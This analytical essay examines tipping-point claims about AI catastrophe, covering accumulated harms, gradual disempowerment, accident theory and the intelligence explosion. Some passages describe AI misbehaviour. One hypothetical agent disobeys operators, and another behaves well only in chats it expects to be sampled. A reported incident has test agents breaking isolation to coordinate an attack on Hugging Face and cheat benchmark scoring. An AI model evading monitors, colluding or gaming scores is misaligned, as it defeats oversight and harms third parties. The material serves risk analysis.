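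### Five questions for the accumulative hypothesis

Kasirzadeh says that what changes state is the "global system", or its economic, political and military parts, none of which is a quantity. Resilience can't be what changes state either, because it is the size of shock that something else can absorb. Her scenario contains better candidates, such as the share of people who trust public institutions, but she doesn't choose one.

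The driver is the accumulated harm from AI, which comes in five kinds with no common unit of measurement. Anyone who says these harms accumulate must be able to add a lost job to a stolen identity, or show how each makes the other worse.

Her answer on feedback is the best of the five. She argues that governments that watch their citizens provoke resistance and respond with more surveillance, which weakens democracy. This is a real loop, but it depends on resistance, and in her 2040 scenario many people have stopped resisting and censor themselves instead. The loop between distrust and disorder is more convincing. Blackouts cause unrest, and the unrest delays repairs, which prolongs the blackouts. This could keep a collapse going once it had begun, but it doesn't explain how society became fragile in the years before.

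Kasirzadeh writes in a footnote that evaluating critical thresholds is beyond the paper's scope, but she describes how one might set a threshold for social risks from AI, using risk analysis, historical precedent, expert consensus and regular updates. Governments set the 1.5 °C target in roughly this way. Her argument, however, depends on the level of harm at which a society tips. That level, if it exists, doesn't depend on what experts agree on.

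She offers no null model. She mentions catastrophe theory, the mathematics of how gradual changes in a system's parameters cause sudden jumps, and says that it suits the subject but is too technical for this paper. The time axis on her graph of the two hypotheses is illustrative and has no units. She leaves later researchers to build dynamic models, test them against historical data and identify early warning signals. These limits are reasonable for a philosophical paper that introduces a hypothesis, but they mean that its tipping vocabulary describes how she expects society to fail without yet making a claim that data could contradict.

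### The same decline with and without tipping

The hypothesis translates easily into the cubic model if x is the condition of society and AI harms slowly lower the driver h. Each equal drop in h then reduces resilience more than the one before. Lowering h from 0 to −0.10 cuts the shock needed to tip society by about 0.16, and lowering it from −0.20 to −0.30 cuts the shock by 0.22, to 0.45. This is the strongest argument for Kasirzadeh's vocabulary, because a society could look fairly healthy and still be close to collapse.

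In the rival account, a society has a fixed reserve of savings, goodwill and spare capacity, like the aquifer in the first section. AI harms drain the reserve, and the society collapses when none is left. This society fits every part of Kasirzadeh's definition, including the weakened resilience, the triggering event and, if nothing refills the reserve, the unrecoverable collapse. A fairer rival account would have the reserve refill at a steady rate while AI harms drain it.

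The timing of shocks helps to distinguish a tipping point from a reserve that nothing refills. Suppose h is −0.30 and a shock of 0.3 takes x from 0.79 down to 0.49. That is still above the ridge at 0.34, so x starts to climb back. A second shock of 0.3 tips society only if it comes within about 1.9 units of model time, before x has recovered enough. The same two shocks would exhaust an unrefilled reserve of 0.45 whether they came a week or ten years apart.

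| Observation | Reserve that nothing refills | Reserve with steady repair | Cubic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small shock | The loss remains | Recovery, slower as AI harms grow | Recovery, slower as AI harms grow |
| Two medium shocks, far apart | As bad as two at once | Less bad than two at once | Less bad than two at once |
| A shock that nearly causes collapse | No recovery | Recovery starts at the usual pace | Recovery barely starts at first |
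| After a collapse, AI harms return to their original level | Reserve stays empty | Reserve refills | Society stays collapsed |

The first row shows that slow recovery alone is not enough to detect tipping, because a reserve with steady repair slows down in the same way. The third row is more useful. At h = −0.30, x rises about twelve times faster from 0.58 than from 0.35, which is just above the ridge, whereas steady repair works at the same pace from any depth. The test in the fourth row is the clearest but requires a collapse, so researchers would have to look for one in small parts of society, such as a single profession or a local news market.

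### Whether anyone could track the damage

One objection Kasirzadeh answers is that humanity survived and recovered from past collapses of civilisations, so a collapse isn't an existential catastrophe. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and quickly disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread but poor evidence that the damage lasts, since the world economy recovered and global connections helped to distribute vaccines.

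*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a better argument for her side. It attributes humanity's resilience to its many separate parts, which historically did not fail at the same time. If hospitals, banks and governments everywhere came to rely on the same few AI models, a single fault could disrupt all of them at once, and there might be no unaffected region to help the others rebuild.

The other objection is that nobody could track or predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions, which would make the hypothesis useless for assessing risk. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is an advantage, because accounting for how harms in different areas interact allows more targeted monitoring of thresholds, compounding effects and early warning signals. She admits that the monitoring needs much more development, but considers it essential.

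This reply shows that monitoring would be valuable, but it doesn't answer the objection that monitoring may be impossible. To watch for a threshold, someone first has to choose a quantity to plot. Early warning signals are also ambiguous in the way Rietkerk and colleagues described for the climate. Kasirzadeh takes as a model the work of financial regulators, who track risk across a whole system, but regulators can add up banks' exposures because all of them are sums of money.

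It is also hard to say what evidence would count against the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh's graph of accumulating risk has zigzags that represent temporary recoveries, so a country that recovers from AI harms fits the hypothesis as well as one that doesn't. The graph's time axis has no units, so a long wait without a collapse wouldn't count against the hypothesis either. The computer simulations she proposes as the next step would help most if they led to a prediction that could turn out to be wrong, such as how much longer a particular institution should take to recover from a scandal in 2030 than in 2025.

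Her advice on governance holds up better. She wants a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, alongside central control over the most advanced AI. Shared monitoring makes sense whether harms tip society, use up a reserve or do neither. But that means the threshold adds little by the test Kopp and colleagues proposed, because nobody would act differently if they learned it was near.

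### A society that pushes back

Jedlička (2026) gives the most detailed criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, which discusses Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group together. He objects that the feedback loops in both papers only make things worse. Neither paper, he argues, seriously considers that people might see what is happening, organise and fight back, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks history makes this unlikely. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on the use of AI.

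The charge about feedback is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh. She writes that society becomes less able to correct itself as harms accumulate, which assumes that it could do so to begin with. She also lists an open problem of how to tell when corrective feedback can no longer contain the damage. But her scenario doesn't use these ideas. It contains no organised opposition to AI before the blackouts, despite mass unemployment.

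In the cubic model, a backlash would act on the driver, h. If people demand limits on AI as the harms grow, h may stop well short of −0.385, and the collapse would not happen. If the backlash is slow, h may pass the threshold first. Jedlička's examples show that people resist, but he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also thinks conflict over AI could itself become dangerous. Citing work on political polarisation, he suggests it could pass a threshold and become self-reinforcing. His alternative therefore also includes a tipping point, with political division as the state variable.

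Jedlička mainly proposes that the expectation of powerful AI may change society before powerful AI arrives, which he calls the "social singularity". If enough people believe that AI will take control, they may prevent it and so make the prediction false. This is a good reason to distrust any forecast of a single smooth path. It also makes his account hard to test, since he allows for revolt, repression, regulation, and even a long, gradual disempowerment interrupted by a sudden revolt. He acknowledges that he hasn't turned his list of social mechanisms into a procedure for building scenarios.

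Krook used "tipping point" more loosely in 2025, predicting a "slow and irrevocable decline" of human autonomy and applying the term to the moment when humanity loses control of society to AI. But if the decline is already irrevocable, the tipping point must have come at or before its start, and the moment Krook describes is the end of the decline.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues consider AI that improves steadily, without any sudden jump in ability. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, through choices such as how to vote or what to buy. Another reason, which is easier to overlook, is that these systems need human labour and thought. A government that needs taxes, soldiers and officials has to keep many of its people reasonably content. Rentier states, which live mainly on income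 from resources such as oil, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

AI that can replace human work would remove this second reason and weaken the first. In the economy, people would lose their jobs and then their part in decisions about what to produce. In culture, AI-made content would come to dominate, and some of it might exploit human weaknesses. The state could become an efficient bureaucracy run by AI, with little room for democratic participation. All of this could happen without anyone intending it, because each company or ministry that hands a task to AI may have a good reason to do so.

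Kulveit and colleagues add that the changes may reinforce one another, because economic power influences culture and politics, and cultural change alters how people vote and spend. For example, an industry run mostly by AI could pay for lobbying and media that make taxes on AI seem unreasonable, and grow faster without them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a more specific chain, in which public debate rewards outrage, which makes human deliberation look inefficient, so institutions delegate more to AI. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge its decisions, and the loss becomes permanent. The chain becomes a loop if less skilled people deliberate worse and so look even less efficient. As with sea ice and solar panels, the loop would need a gain of at least 1 to sustain itself, and nobody has estimated the gain.

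*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) combines this argument with Kasirzadeh's. It defines gradual loss of control in her terms, as accumulated disruptions that weaken resilience until a critical event, but illustrates it with a scenario of gradual disempowerment, in which widespread AI displaces people from viable jobs until they can't afford to survive. That scenario has no feedback and no critical event. Combining the two arguments also hides a difference in how they end. In Kasirzadeh's, society stops working, with blackouts and wars, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear a society that might work very well, with full warehouses and reliable electricity, but in which people have no say in how it is run.

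### Whether disempowerment needs a threshold

Suppose that people's influence over institutions is proportional to how much those institutions need them. If AI takes over 95% of the necessary work, people lose roughly 95% of that influence. The loss is catastrophic, but it rises steadily with AI's share of the work, so there is no threshold. A threshold matters to Kulveit and colleagues' claim that the loss could be "effectively irreversible", because a proportional loss would reverse if AI's share of the work fell again.

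Two small models, meant only as illustrations, show what irreversibility would require. Let a be human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, the range *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses to score human agency. Let p be the pressure from AI, the share of their influence that people lose per unit of time.

$$\frac{da}{dt} = a(1-a) - pa \qquad\qquad \frac{da}{dt} = a^2(1-a) - pa$$

In the left equation, people use the influence they have to win back what they have lost. The right equation is the same except that a is squared, which assumes that people with little influence also find it harder to organise. The table shows the influence that remains once each model settles, as the pressure rises step by step and then falls back.

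| Pressure p | Influence regained in proportion (left) | Influence regained by organising (right) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Back to 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |

The models are indistinguishable at low pressure. When pressure rises above 0.25, influence in the model on the right can settle only at zero, and once it has fallen below 0.11, returning the pressure to its original level no longer restores it. So a gradual loss of influence can be severe without any threshold, but it is permanent only if something stops people from recovering once their influence is low.

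Groups with little influence have often gained more, which offers some hope. Workers and women, for example, won the vote when they had little formal power. Kulveit and colleagues have a strong reply, which is that society couldn't do without the work those groups did. A strike by writers works only as long as studios need writers. The disagreement with Jedlička is therefore about timing. His examples are good precedents if people organise while employers and governments still depend on them, but not if they wait until AI can do their work.

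A permanent loss doesn't require a second stable state either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment by two conditions, the loss of influence and the permanent absence of any realistic way to restore it. A low score for agency today satisfies only the first. The second could result from feedback, as in the model on the right, or from one-way losses, such as draining a reserve that nothing refills. For example, if the last people who knew how to run a power grid died without training successors, that knowledge would be lost without any threshold being crossed.

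Competition could also produce a one-way loss. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If the work of these teams reflects human values less well, but they keep outperforming people working without AI, important work will drift away from those values. The same pressure could act between countries, and those that protect human roles may fall behind those that don't. This weakens one of Jedlička's better points, his prediction that the European Union, China and the United States will diverge too much for disempowerment to be global.

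The choice of state variable also affects how bad the outcome is. Average human influence could fall close to zero while a few owners of AI companies, or a few politicians, became extremely powerful. That would be a disaster for most people, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control. For the owners to lose control too, something must stop them from directing their own companies. Competition might do so if owners who restrained their AI systems lost business to those who did not. This step is weaker than the rest of the argument, since shareholders today hardly know what their companies do and still receive the profits. A score for average agency can't distinguish between these outcomes, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that its score doesn't settle how influence is distributed.

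### Models of lost skill

The formal models that come closest to these arguments deal with individual skill, which is easier to measure. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models people's adaptive capacity, which declines when AI substitutes for their own efforts. In an environment that supports learning well enough, capacity has two stable states, one high and one at zero. Heavy use of AI can remove the high state. If heavy use lasts long enough for capacity to fall below the threshold between the two states, the model predicts that taking the AI away won't bring the capacity back. People would need apprenticeships, protected practice or deliberate retraining to recover it.

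*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a model in which people keep their skills until AI capability reaches about 0.85 on the model's scale, then rapidly become dependent on AI. It also predicts that occasional AI failures make people more capable, and that doing 20% of tasks without AI would preserve most of their skill. Its main evidence of real deskilling is a study of endoscopists, doctors who look for precancerous growths during colonoscopies. After 12 weeks of working with AI assistance, their detection rate without it was 21% lower.

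A 21% decline is worrying, but any model in which unused skills fade would predict a decline. The two threshold models differ from simple fading, and from each other, in what they predict next. In *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression*, the loss past the ridge is explicitly more than slow adjustment, so doctors who had lost enough skill would not recover by returning to normal work. *The enrichment paradox* calls the dependent state one that people can't leave, but describes recovery from it as prohibitively slow, which is a different claim. To distinguish these predictions, researchers could remove the AI for a year, test the doctors every month, and see whether those who lost the most skill regain it at the same rate as the others, more slowly, or not at all.

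## Accident theory and complex-systems safety applied to AI

Theories are hard to test on a whole society, but accident researchers have long studied how smaller systems, such as power stations and chemical plants, can fail disastrously without any single large mistake. Writers on AI have borrowed two of their theories. They also draw on the wider study of complex systems, whose many interacting parts together behave in ways that the parts alone would not suggest. Most of this work does not depend on a threshold, and some of it leads to testable claims.

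### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, after studying the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The pumps supplying water to the plant's steam generators stopped, and the backup pumps were useless because maintenance staff had left their valves shut. A relief valve then opened, as it should have, but stuck open. The operators thought it had closed because an indicator light had gone out, but the light showed only whether the valve was receiving the signal to open. Believing the reactor held too much water, they cut back the emergency cooling.

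Perrow attributed the accident to two properties of the plant. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that small faults can combine in ways that nobody planned for and operators can't quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, meaning that each step follows the last so quickly that there is little time to pause or improvise. He expected any plant with both properties to have a serious accident eventually, however careful its staff. He called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent. A university is also complex, but it is loosely coupled, so a scheduling error rarely hurts anyone.

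The fast chain of failures resembles the cascades that Kasirzadeh describes, but Perrow's theory has no driver that pushes the plant towards a threshold. A plant could be as prone to accidents on its first day as on its last. The theory is also hard to refute, since thirty years without an accident might just be luck. Todd La Porte and others answered Perrow with studies of aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people do complex, tightly coupled work with few serious accidents.

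Perrow's warning about faults that combine applies to AI because developers rely on several layers of protection. They may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its output and have a second model watch for misbehaviour. Clawdemy's *Summary*, a set of course notes that draws on Perrow, explains that such layers are highly reliable together only if they fail independently, and that real layers often share blind spots. If three layers each miss one attack in ten and fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets through. If half of each layer's misses are attacks that all three miss, about one in 20 gets through, fifty times as many. A developer can find out which case applies by testing the layers together as well as separately.

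### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed the other theory, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Older methods trace an accident back through a chain of broken parts. Leveson starts from the limits within which a system is safe, which she calls safety constraints, and the controller that is supposed to enforce them. Accidents happen when this control fails, which is possible even if every part works as designed. The indicator light at Three Mile Island worked as designed, but in STAMP's terms, the operators lacked feedback about the valve and so misunderstood the state of the plant.

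STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is Leveson's method for finding such failures in advance. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They note that "loss of control" can mean anything from the sudden escape of a superintelligent system to gradual disempowerment or a fault in a current product. STAMP lets them describe all of these in the same way, because it treats every accident as a loss of control. For the same reason, the general theory makes no prediction about AI, and predictions come from applying the method to a particular system.

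### One analysis, step by step

Barrett and colleagues work through an imaginary case. An intelligence agency has legal access to the chats of suspected terrorists, and uses an AI agent to flag conversations in which someone is planning a bombing.

The analysis begins with the loss to prevent and the hazard that could lead to it. Here, the loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a bomb threat that nobody has identified.

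The second step is to draw the control structure. Human operators are the controllers of the monitoring process, which includes the AI agent and the intelligence officer who receives its flags. For feedback, they read samples of flagged and unflagged chats and compare the flags with threats they learn about elsewhere. They can respond by updating the agent, changing which terms lead to a flag, or having people screen the flagged chats before anyone acts on them.

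In the third step, the analysts ask how each of the operators' actions could be unsafe. The table shows STPA's four possibilities, with an example of each from Barrett and colleagues. The last column gives a way an agency could check.

| How an action can be unsafe | In the chat-monitoring case | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | Operators leave an inadequate agent in service | Set an error rate that requires withdrawal, and record whether operators obey it |
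| Somebody takes it when it isn't needed | Operators make a needless update that causes errors elsewhere | Run the agent on the same old chats before and after each update |
| It comes at the wrong time | Operators withdraw the agent too late | Measure the time from the first known miss to withdrawal |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | Operators put the agent back in service, wrongly believing it is safe | Require it to pass the test that it failed |

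The last step is to ask why each of these might happen. Barrett and colleagues list more than a dozen scenarios. Some are quite ordinary, such as operators miscalculating the error rate from their samples, or an update taking so long to approve that the suspects have already changed their code words. In others, the agent causes the problem. Its developers may have trained it to value privacy so highly that it doesn't flag chats that would identify people.

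In one scenario, the failure would be hard to trace to a broken part. Operators tell an AI agent to flag every chat that contains a certain term. The agent works out that this would overwhelm the staff with false alarms, so it ignores the instruction. The operators notice and force it to comply, and the false alarms make them more likely to miss a real threat. The operators were right to want obedience and the agent was right about the false alarms, but neither understood the whole situation.

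Suppose 20 out of 10,000 unflagged chats contain a real threat. An operator who reads 200 at random has only about a one in three chance of finding at least one threat, and would have to read about 1,400 for a 95% chance. In another scenario, the agent can predict which chats the operators will sample and behaves well only in those. No sample size would then be enough, so the agency would have to keep the choice of chats secret from the agent.

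This analysis contains no tipping points. The safety constraints are limits that people choose, as governments chose the 1.5 °C target, and crossing one doesn't make the damage self-reinforcing. Each of the unsafe actions would be worth preventing whether or not a threshold existed.

Barrett and colleagues come closest to the accumulative hypothesis when they describe how controls wear out. Following Leveson, they write that organisations grow complacent when nothing goes wrong, and that weaknesses pile up until some event exposes several at once. A common mistake is then to deal only with that event and leave the weaknesses in place. Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario blurs this distinction between trigger and driver, but in Barrett and colleagues' account auditors can look for the weaknesses one at a time. Accidents also partly correct the complacency, because people usually tighten the controls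 again after an accident they can recover from.

Barrett and colleagues describe another scenario that might amplify itself, but they don't treat it as a feedback loop or ask whether it has a threshold. People who depend on an AI system become reluctant to switch it off, and if it stays on, they may come to depend on it more.

The study covers only one simple kind of control system, already in operation, and leaves out interactions among AI agents, self-improving systems and systems with no single controller. Barrett and colleagues don't claim their framework is the best, and they say that no method of hazard analysis is certain to find every hazard. They found it straightforward to apply, but they had designed both the framework and the example.

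Barrett and colleagues rely partly on an analogy to justify applying STPA to more advanced AI. They argue that a chief executive already controls something more capable than any one person, a company of thousands. But staff can resign, report wrongdoing or refuse an order, and they don't think thousands of times faster than their boss. Barrett and colleagues concede that speed and large-scale deception may make AI a different problem, and they leave open whether the method would work for AI at least as capable as people. They suggest that if such a system turned out to be uncontrollable, the analysis could still help by showing its designers that they shouldn't build it.

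### General lessons and claims about AI

In *Complex Systems*, a chapter of his textbook on AI safety, Hendrycks (2024) classifies both AI systems and the societies that use them as complex systems, which behave in surprising ways and can't be understood by examining their parts in isolation. He also stresses that attempts to change them often have unintended side effects.

The textbook section *Complex Systems for AI Safety* illustrates side effects with examples that have little to do with AI. Around 1900, Argentina taxed bachelors but exempted any man who could show that a woman had turned down his proposal, so some men paid women to say that they had. When a university campus banned single-use water bottles, people bought more sugary drinks. These examples are a good reason to test an AI policy before relying on it, but they don't help predict which policy will fail.

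The section also makes testable claims about AI. One is that new behaviours can "switch on" as systems grow, so a safe small system may become unsafe when scaled up. How often AI models make such jumps is disputed. Another is that scaling up a small system that works is still more likely to succeed than building a large one from scratch. Developers could test this by building the same product both ways and counting the failures.

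A third claim is that making AI safe will probably take trial and error. That approach is reasonable as long as the errors are small enough to learn from. If AI could cause an unrecoverable catastrophe, the trials would have to stop short of it, so people would need to know roughly where the threshold lies. The general theory of complex systems doesn't provide a way to find it.

### Risks from many agents

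*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report led by Lewis Hammond, covers interactions among AI agents, which Barrett and colleagues left out. It describes three ways a group of agents can fail: miscoordination, where agents with the same goals get in each other's way; conflict, where agents with different goals work against each other; and collusion, where agents cooperate when people don't want them to. It also lists seven factors that make such failures more likely, including network effects, selection pressures and destabilising dynamics.

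A classification like this can be more or less useful, but it can't be false. Its three types of failure cover nearly anything that could go wrong among agents. That breadth is useful in a checklist but would be a weakness in a theory, because the theory would fit agents that cooperate as easily as agents that fight. The claim that AI agents will collude even when their developers try to keep them apart can be tested, and there is now evidence for it.

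In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had tasks that a flaw in the benchmark made impossible, and they tried to use the attack to cheat the scoring.

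Whether this was a cascade depends on why so many agents joined. In a cascade, each agent that joins makes others more likely to join. But the agents may simply have been alike, so that each would have reacted the same way to the same news. METR's findings support both explanations.

One argument for a cascade is that participation rose from about 20% of the agents active in the shared channel to over 90% after one agent's finding spread. Some agents also organised others. In a random sample of 30, nine had received work directly or indirectly from a single organiser. Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the group.

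On the other side, about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one model, and nearly all had tasks from the same benchmark. Another group had set up its own channel about five hours before the main one, apparently without contact between the two, which suggests that the model was already prone to this behaviour. Researchers who spoke to METR said that models of this kind had been improvising such channels since at least May.

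The agents clearly influenced one another, since hundreds dropped other work to act on a discovery that a few had made. But METR's figures don't establish that agents joined because others had joined. The shape of the rise in participation could help settle this. If agents join because others have, the share taking part should grow fastest when about half have joined, whereas if each reacts separately to the same news, it should grow fastest at the start. This test may be hard to apply, because METR had to reconstruct the times of individual actions and new batches of agents kept arriving while the attack was being organised.

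METR also studied only agents that had used the channel, so there is no comparison group. A direct test would present fresh copies of the model with the same discovery in a sealed environment and show only some of them that hundreds of others had already joined. If both groups joined at the same rate, that would be evidence against the cascade explanation.

Another reason for caution is that METR had six days to examine over a thousand very long transcripts, so it delegated much of the reading to AI agents. It warns that these agents often made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the attackers coordinated. A few copies of the model used for this analysis had also taken part in the attack.

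Unlike the accounts of social collapse, the incident has a state variable that anyone can plot, the share of agents taking part. However, nobody has identified a threshold. It also isn't clear that the change would have lasted, because a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably for an outside reason that METR couldn't identify.

The incident also seems to fit the fourth kind of unsafe action in the STPA table, ending a precaution too soon. After agents overloaded one of OpenAI's internal systems on 4 July, the company paused a number of evaluations, replaced the system and approved a restart on 7 July. By the next day agents were communicating again. Barrett and colleagues had published the category seven months earlier, so they didn't invent it to fit the case. But almost any accident that follows a restart would fit it, and the match would be more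 impressive if someone had applied STPA to OpenAI's tests beforehand and named this failure.

### Whether "complex" explains anything

The forum post *On Complexity Science* mocks complex-systems researchers who simulate toy scenarios and draw sweeping conclusions, usually that something is "hard to predict". Managers of an AI project can say that complex systems are unpredictable whether the project fails or succeeds, so calling a system complex explains neither outcome. It can also excuse people from blame for an accident by implying that nobody could have foreseen it. In the comments, a defender of the field replies that shallow claims often turn out to be useful and that treating a problem as a network has served them well.

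A more substantial defence of calling AI a complex system is that the label changes which safeguards people build. *Complex Systems are Hard to Control* argues that simple attempts to control such systems have unintended consequences, and proposes safety measures that take this into account. Its examples of complex systems include financial markets, ecosystems and pathogens. Pathogens are an awkward example, because vaccination eradicated smallpox. Complexity makes control harder, but how much harder varies from case to case.

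The defence succeeds when the label leads to a safeguard that people would otherwise have missed. Testing agents one at a time shows how each behaves alone. Someone who thinks about the group would also limit how many copies of one model run side by side, watch for messages between them and plan how to stop them all at once. These steps involve no threshold, and they pass the test that Kopp and colleagues set for tipping points because people would act differently if they accepted the idea. But OpenAI already intended to keep agents isolated, and that idea did not require a theory of complexity.

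Experiments are needed to show whether the theory helps people find more hazards than common sense does. Barrett and colleagues cite earlier work in which analysts using STPA found causes that less structured methods may miss, but they didn't compare their own framework with any other. A fair trial would give the same AI system to two teams, only one of them trained in STPA, and later count how many of the problems that occurred each team had listed in advance.

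The choice of theory also affects what investigators look for after an accident. Soon after the attack on Hugging Face became public, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Leveson's followers distrust the search for a single cause, but METR's approach is closer to theirs than the phrase "root cause" suggests. METR wants to look well beyond the last event in the chain, to the agents' motives and how training and deployment produced them. An inquiry that stopped at motives would still be incomplete, because even if retraining removed the model's urge to cheat, the next model would face the same impossible tasks and possibly another unguarded way to reach its neighbours.

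## The intelligence explosion as a threshold with a number

The arguments in the last two sections either have no threshold or give no value for it, but an older argument about AI has one with a number. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Economists have since worked out when that would be true, and the answer depends largely on the returns parameter, r. This is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of the total research that has gone into it. If AI does all the research, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1, even though machines are still improving machines.

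Many writers call this process recursive self-improvement, but they use the term inconsistently. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that on one definition it would apply to almost any technology, since most technologies help improve themselves. They ask instead whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of human researchers and chips, which is the version of the claim that has a threshold.

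### Deriving the threshold

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a fixed stock of chips can do with it. Let K be the total research done so far.

$$A = K^r \qquad\qquad \frac{dK}{dt} = A$$

The left equation describes how hard improvements are to find. At r = 1, doubling A takes as much new research as everyone has done up to that point. At r = 0.5, it takes three times that amount. The right equation assumes that AI does the research on a fixed number of chips, so research speeds up only because better software lets the same chips do more of it.

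K has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for each doubling of A, so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. It also starts with twice the research capacity. Dividing one by the other gives the time it takes:

$$\frac{\text{time for one doubling}}{\text{time for the doubling before}} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\frac{1}{r}-1}$$

The table applies this rule, with the length of the first doubling as the unit of time. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

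| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 | 8.3 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 24.6 | 164 |

At r = 1.2 the doubling times add up to at most 9.2 units, however many doublings there are, so the equations predict infinite efficiency within a finite time. No real software can reach that, so r must fall at some point.

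Published models usually allow for one more effect, which is that researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work. The research group Epoch AI uses this equation, from the economist Charles Jones, where E is current research effort and θ is a constant:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as the software improves, and λ measures how much extra effort helps at any given moment. If AI does all the research on fixed chips, E is proportional to A, and the growth rate on the left is proportional to A^(λ − β), so it rises with A only if λ is larger than β. The returns parameter r is the ratio λ/β, so the threshold is again 1. The shorter derivation is the special case in which λ = 1 and no research is duplicated. With λ = 0.5, ten doublings at r = 1.2 take 7.8 units instead of 6.3, so duplication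 slows the explosion but doesn't change the threshold.

### Estimates from past research

Researchers can estimate r before research is automated, because improvements also get harder for human researchers to find. If software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses a survey in which the median computer algorithm improved by 28% a year. Jobs and degrees in computing grew by about 7% a year over a similar period, which gives an r of 4. Forethought considers the assumptions behind this figure questionable, so it advises treating the figure with particular suspicion.

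*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) sets out more careful methods. The table gives the results for software, as reported in Forethought and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*

| Field | Central estimate of r | Data on progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (the Stockfish program) | 0.83 | Measured gain from each update |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | One average growth rate |
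| Computer vision | 1.4 | One average growth rate |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | One average growth rate |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | One average growth rate |

The chess estimate is the best of these. Stockfish's developers measure how much each update improves its play, and Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. It measured effort by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes. If the errors follow a normal curve, the standard error of 0.15 leaves roughly a one in eight chance that r is above 1. Developing a chess engine is also very different from developing large AI models.

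The other four estimates are above 1, but each rests on a single growth rate and measures effort by the number of people publishing in the field. The computer vision estimate has a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Some of the estimates also measure a different kind of efficiency from the one the derivation needs, which is how much work software does on the same chips. The vision estimate measures the computing power needed for training, and the reinforcement learning estimate measures the amount of data needed.

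Forethought starts from the vision estimate and gives two reasons to raise it. Improvements made after training combine with better training methods, and AI also becomes able to do new things, which efficiency figures miss. Forethought guesses that each could raise the estimate by up to a factor of two, and puts r at about 1 to 4. It then lowers this range to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical progress took place while computing power was growing fast. The adjustments are reasonable, but they are judgements, and they affect the final range more than the measurements do.

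Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, replaces r with two numbers, the returns to efficiency and the returns to capability, and an explosion needs both to exceed 1. In the standard model, enough weak researchers can always do the work of a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI, since it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency, which lets the same chips do more of the tasks AI can already do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

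He puts the returns to efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52, and the returns to capability at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. When he drew a random value for each input from its range of uncertainty, 49% of the draws led to an explosion. Nearly half the uncertainty came from one input, the rate at which efficiency has been improving, for which existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. The 49% figure also leaves out the possibility that research will run short of computing power for experiments or training, which may be the most serious objection to the argument.

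### Whether research needs more chips

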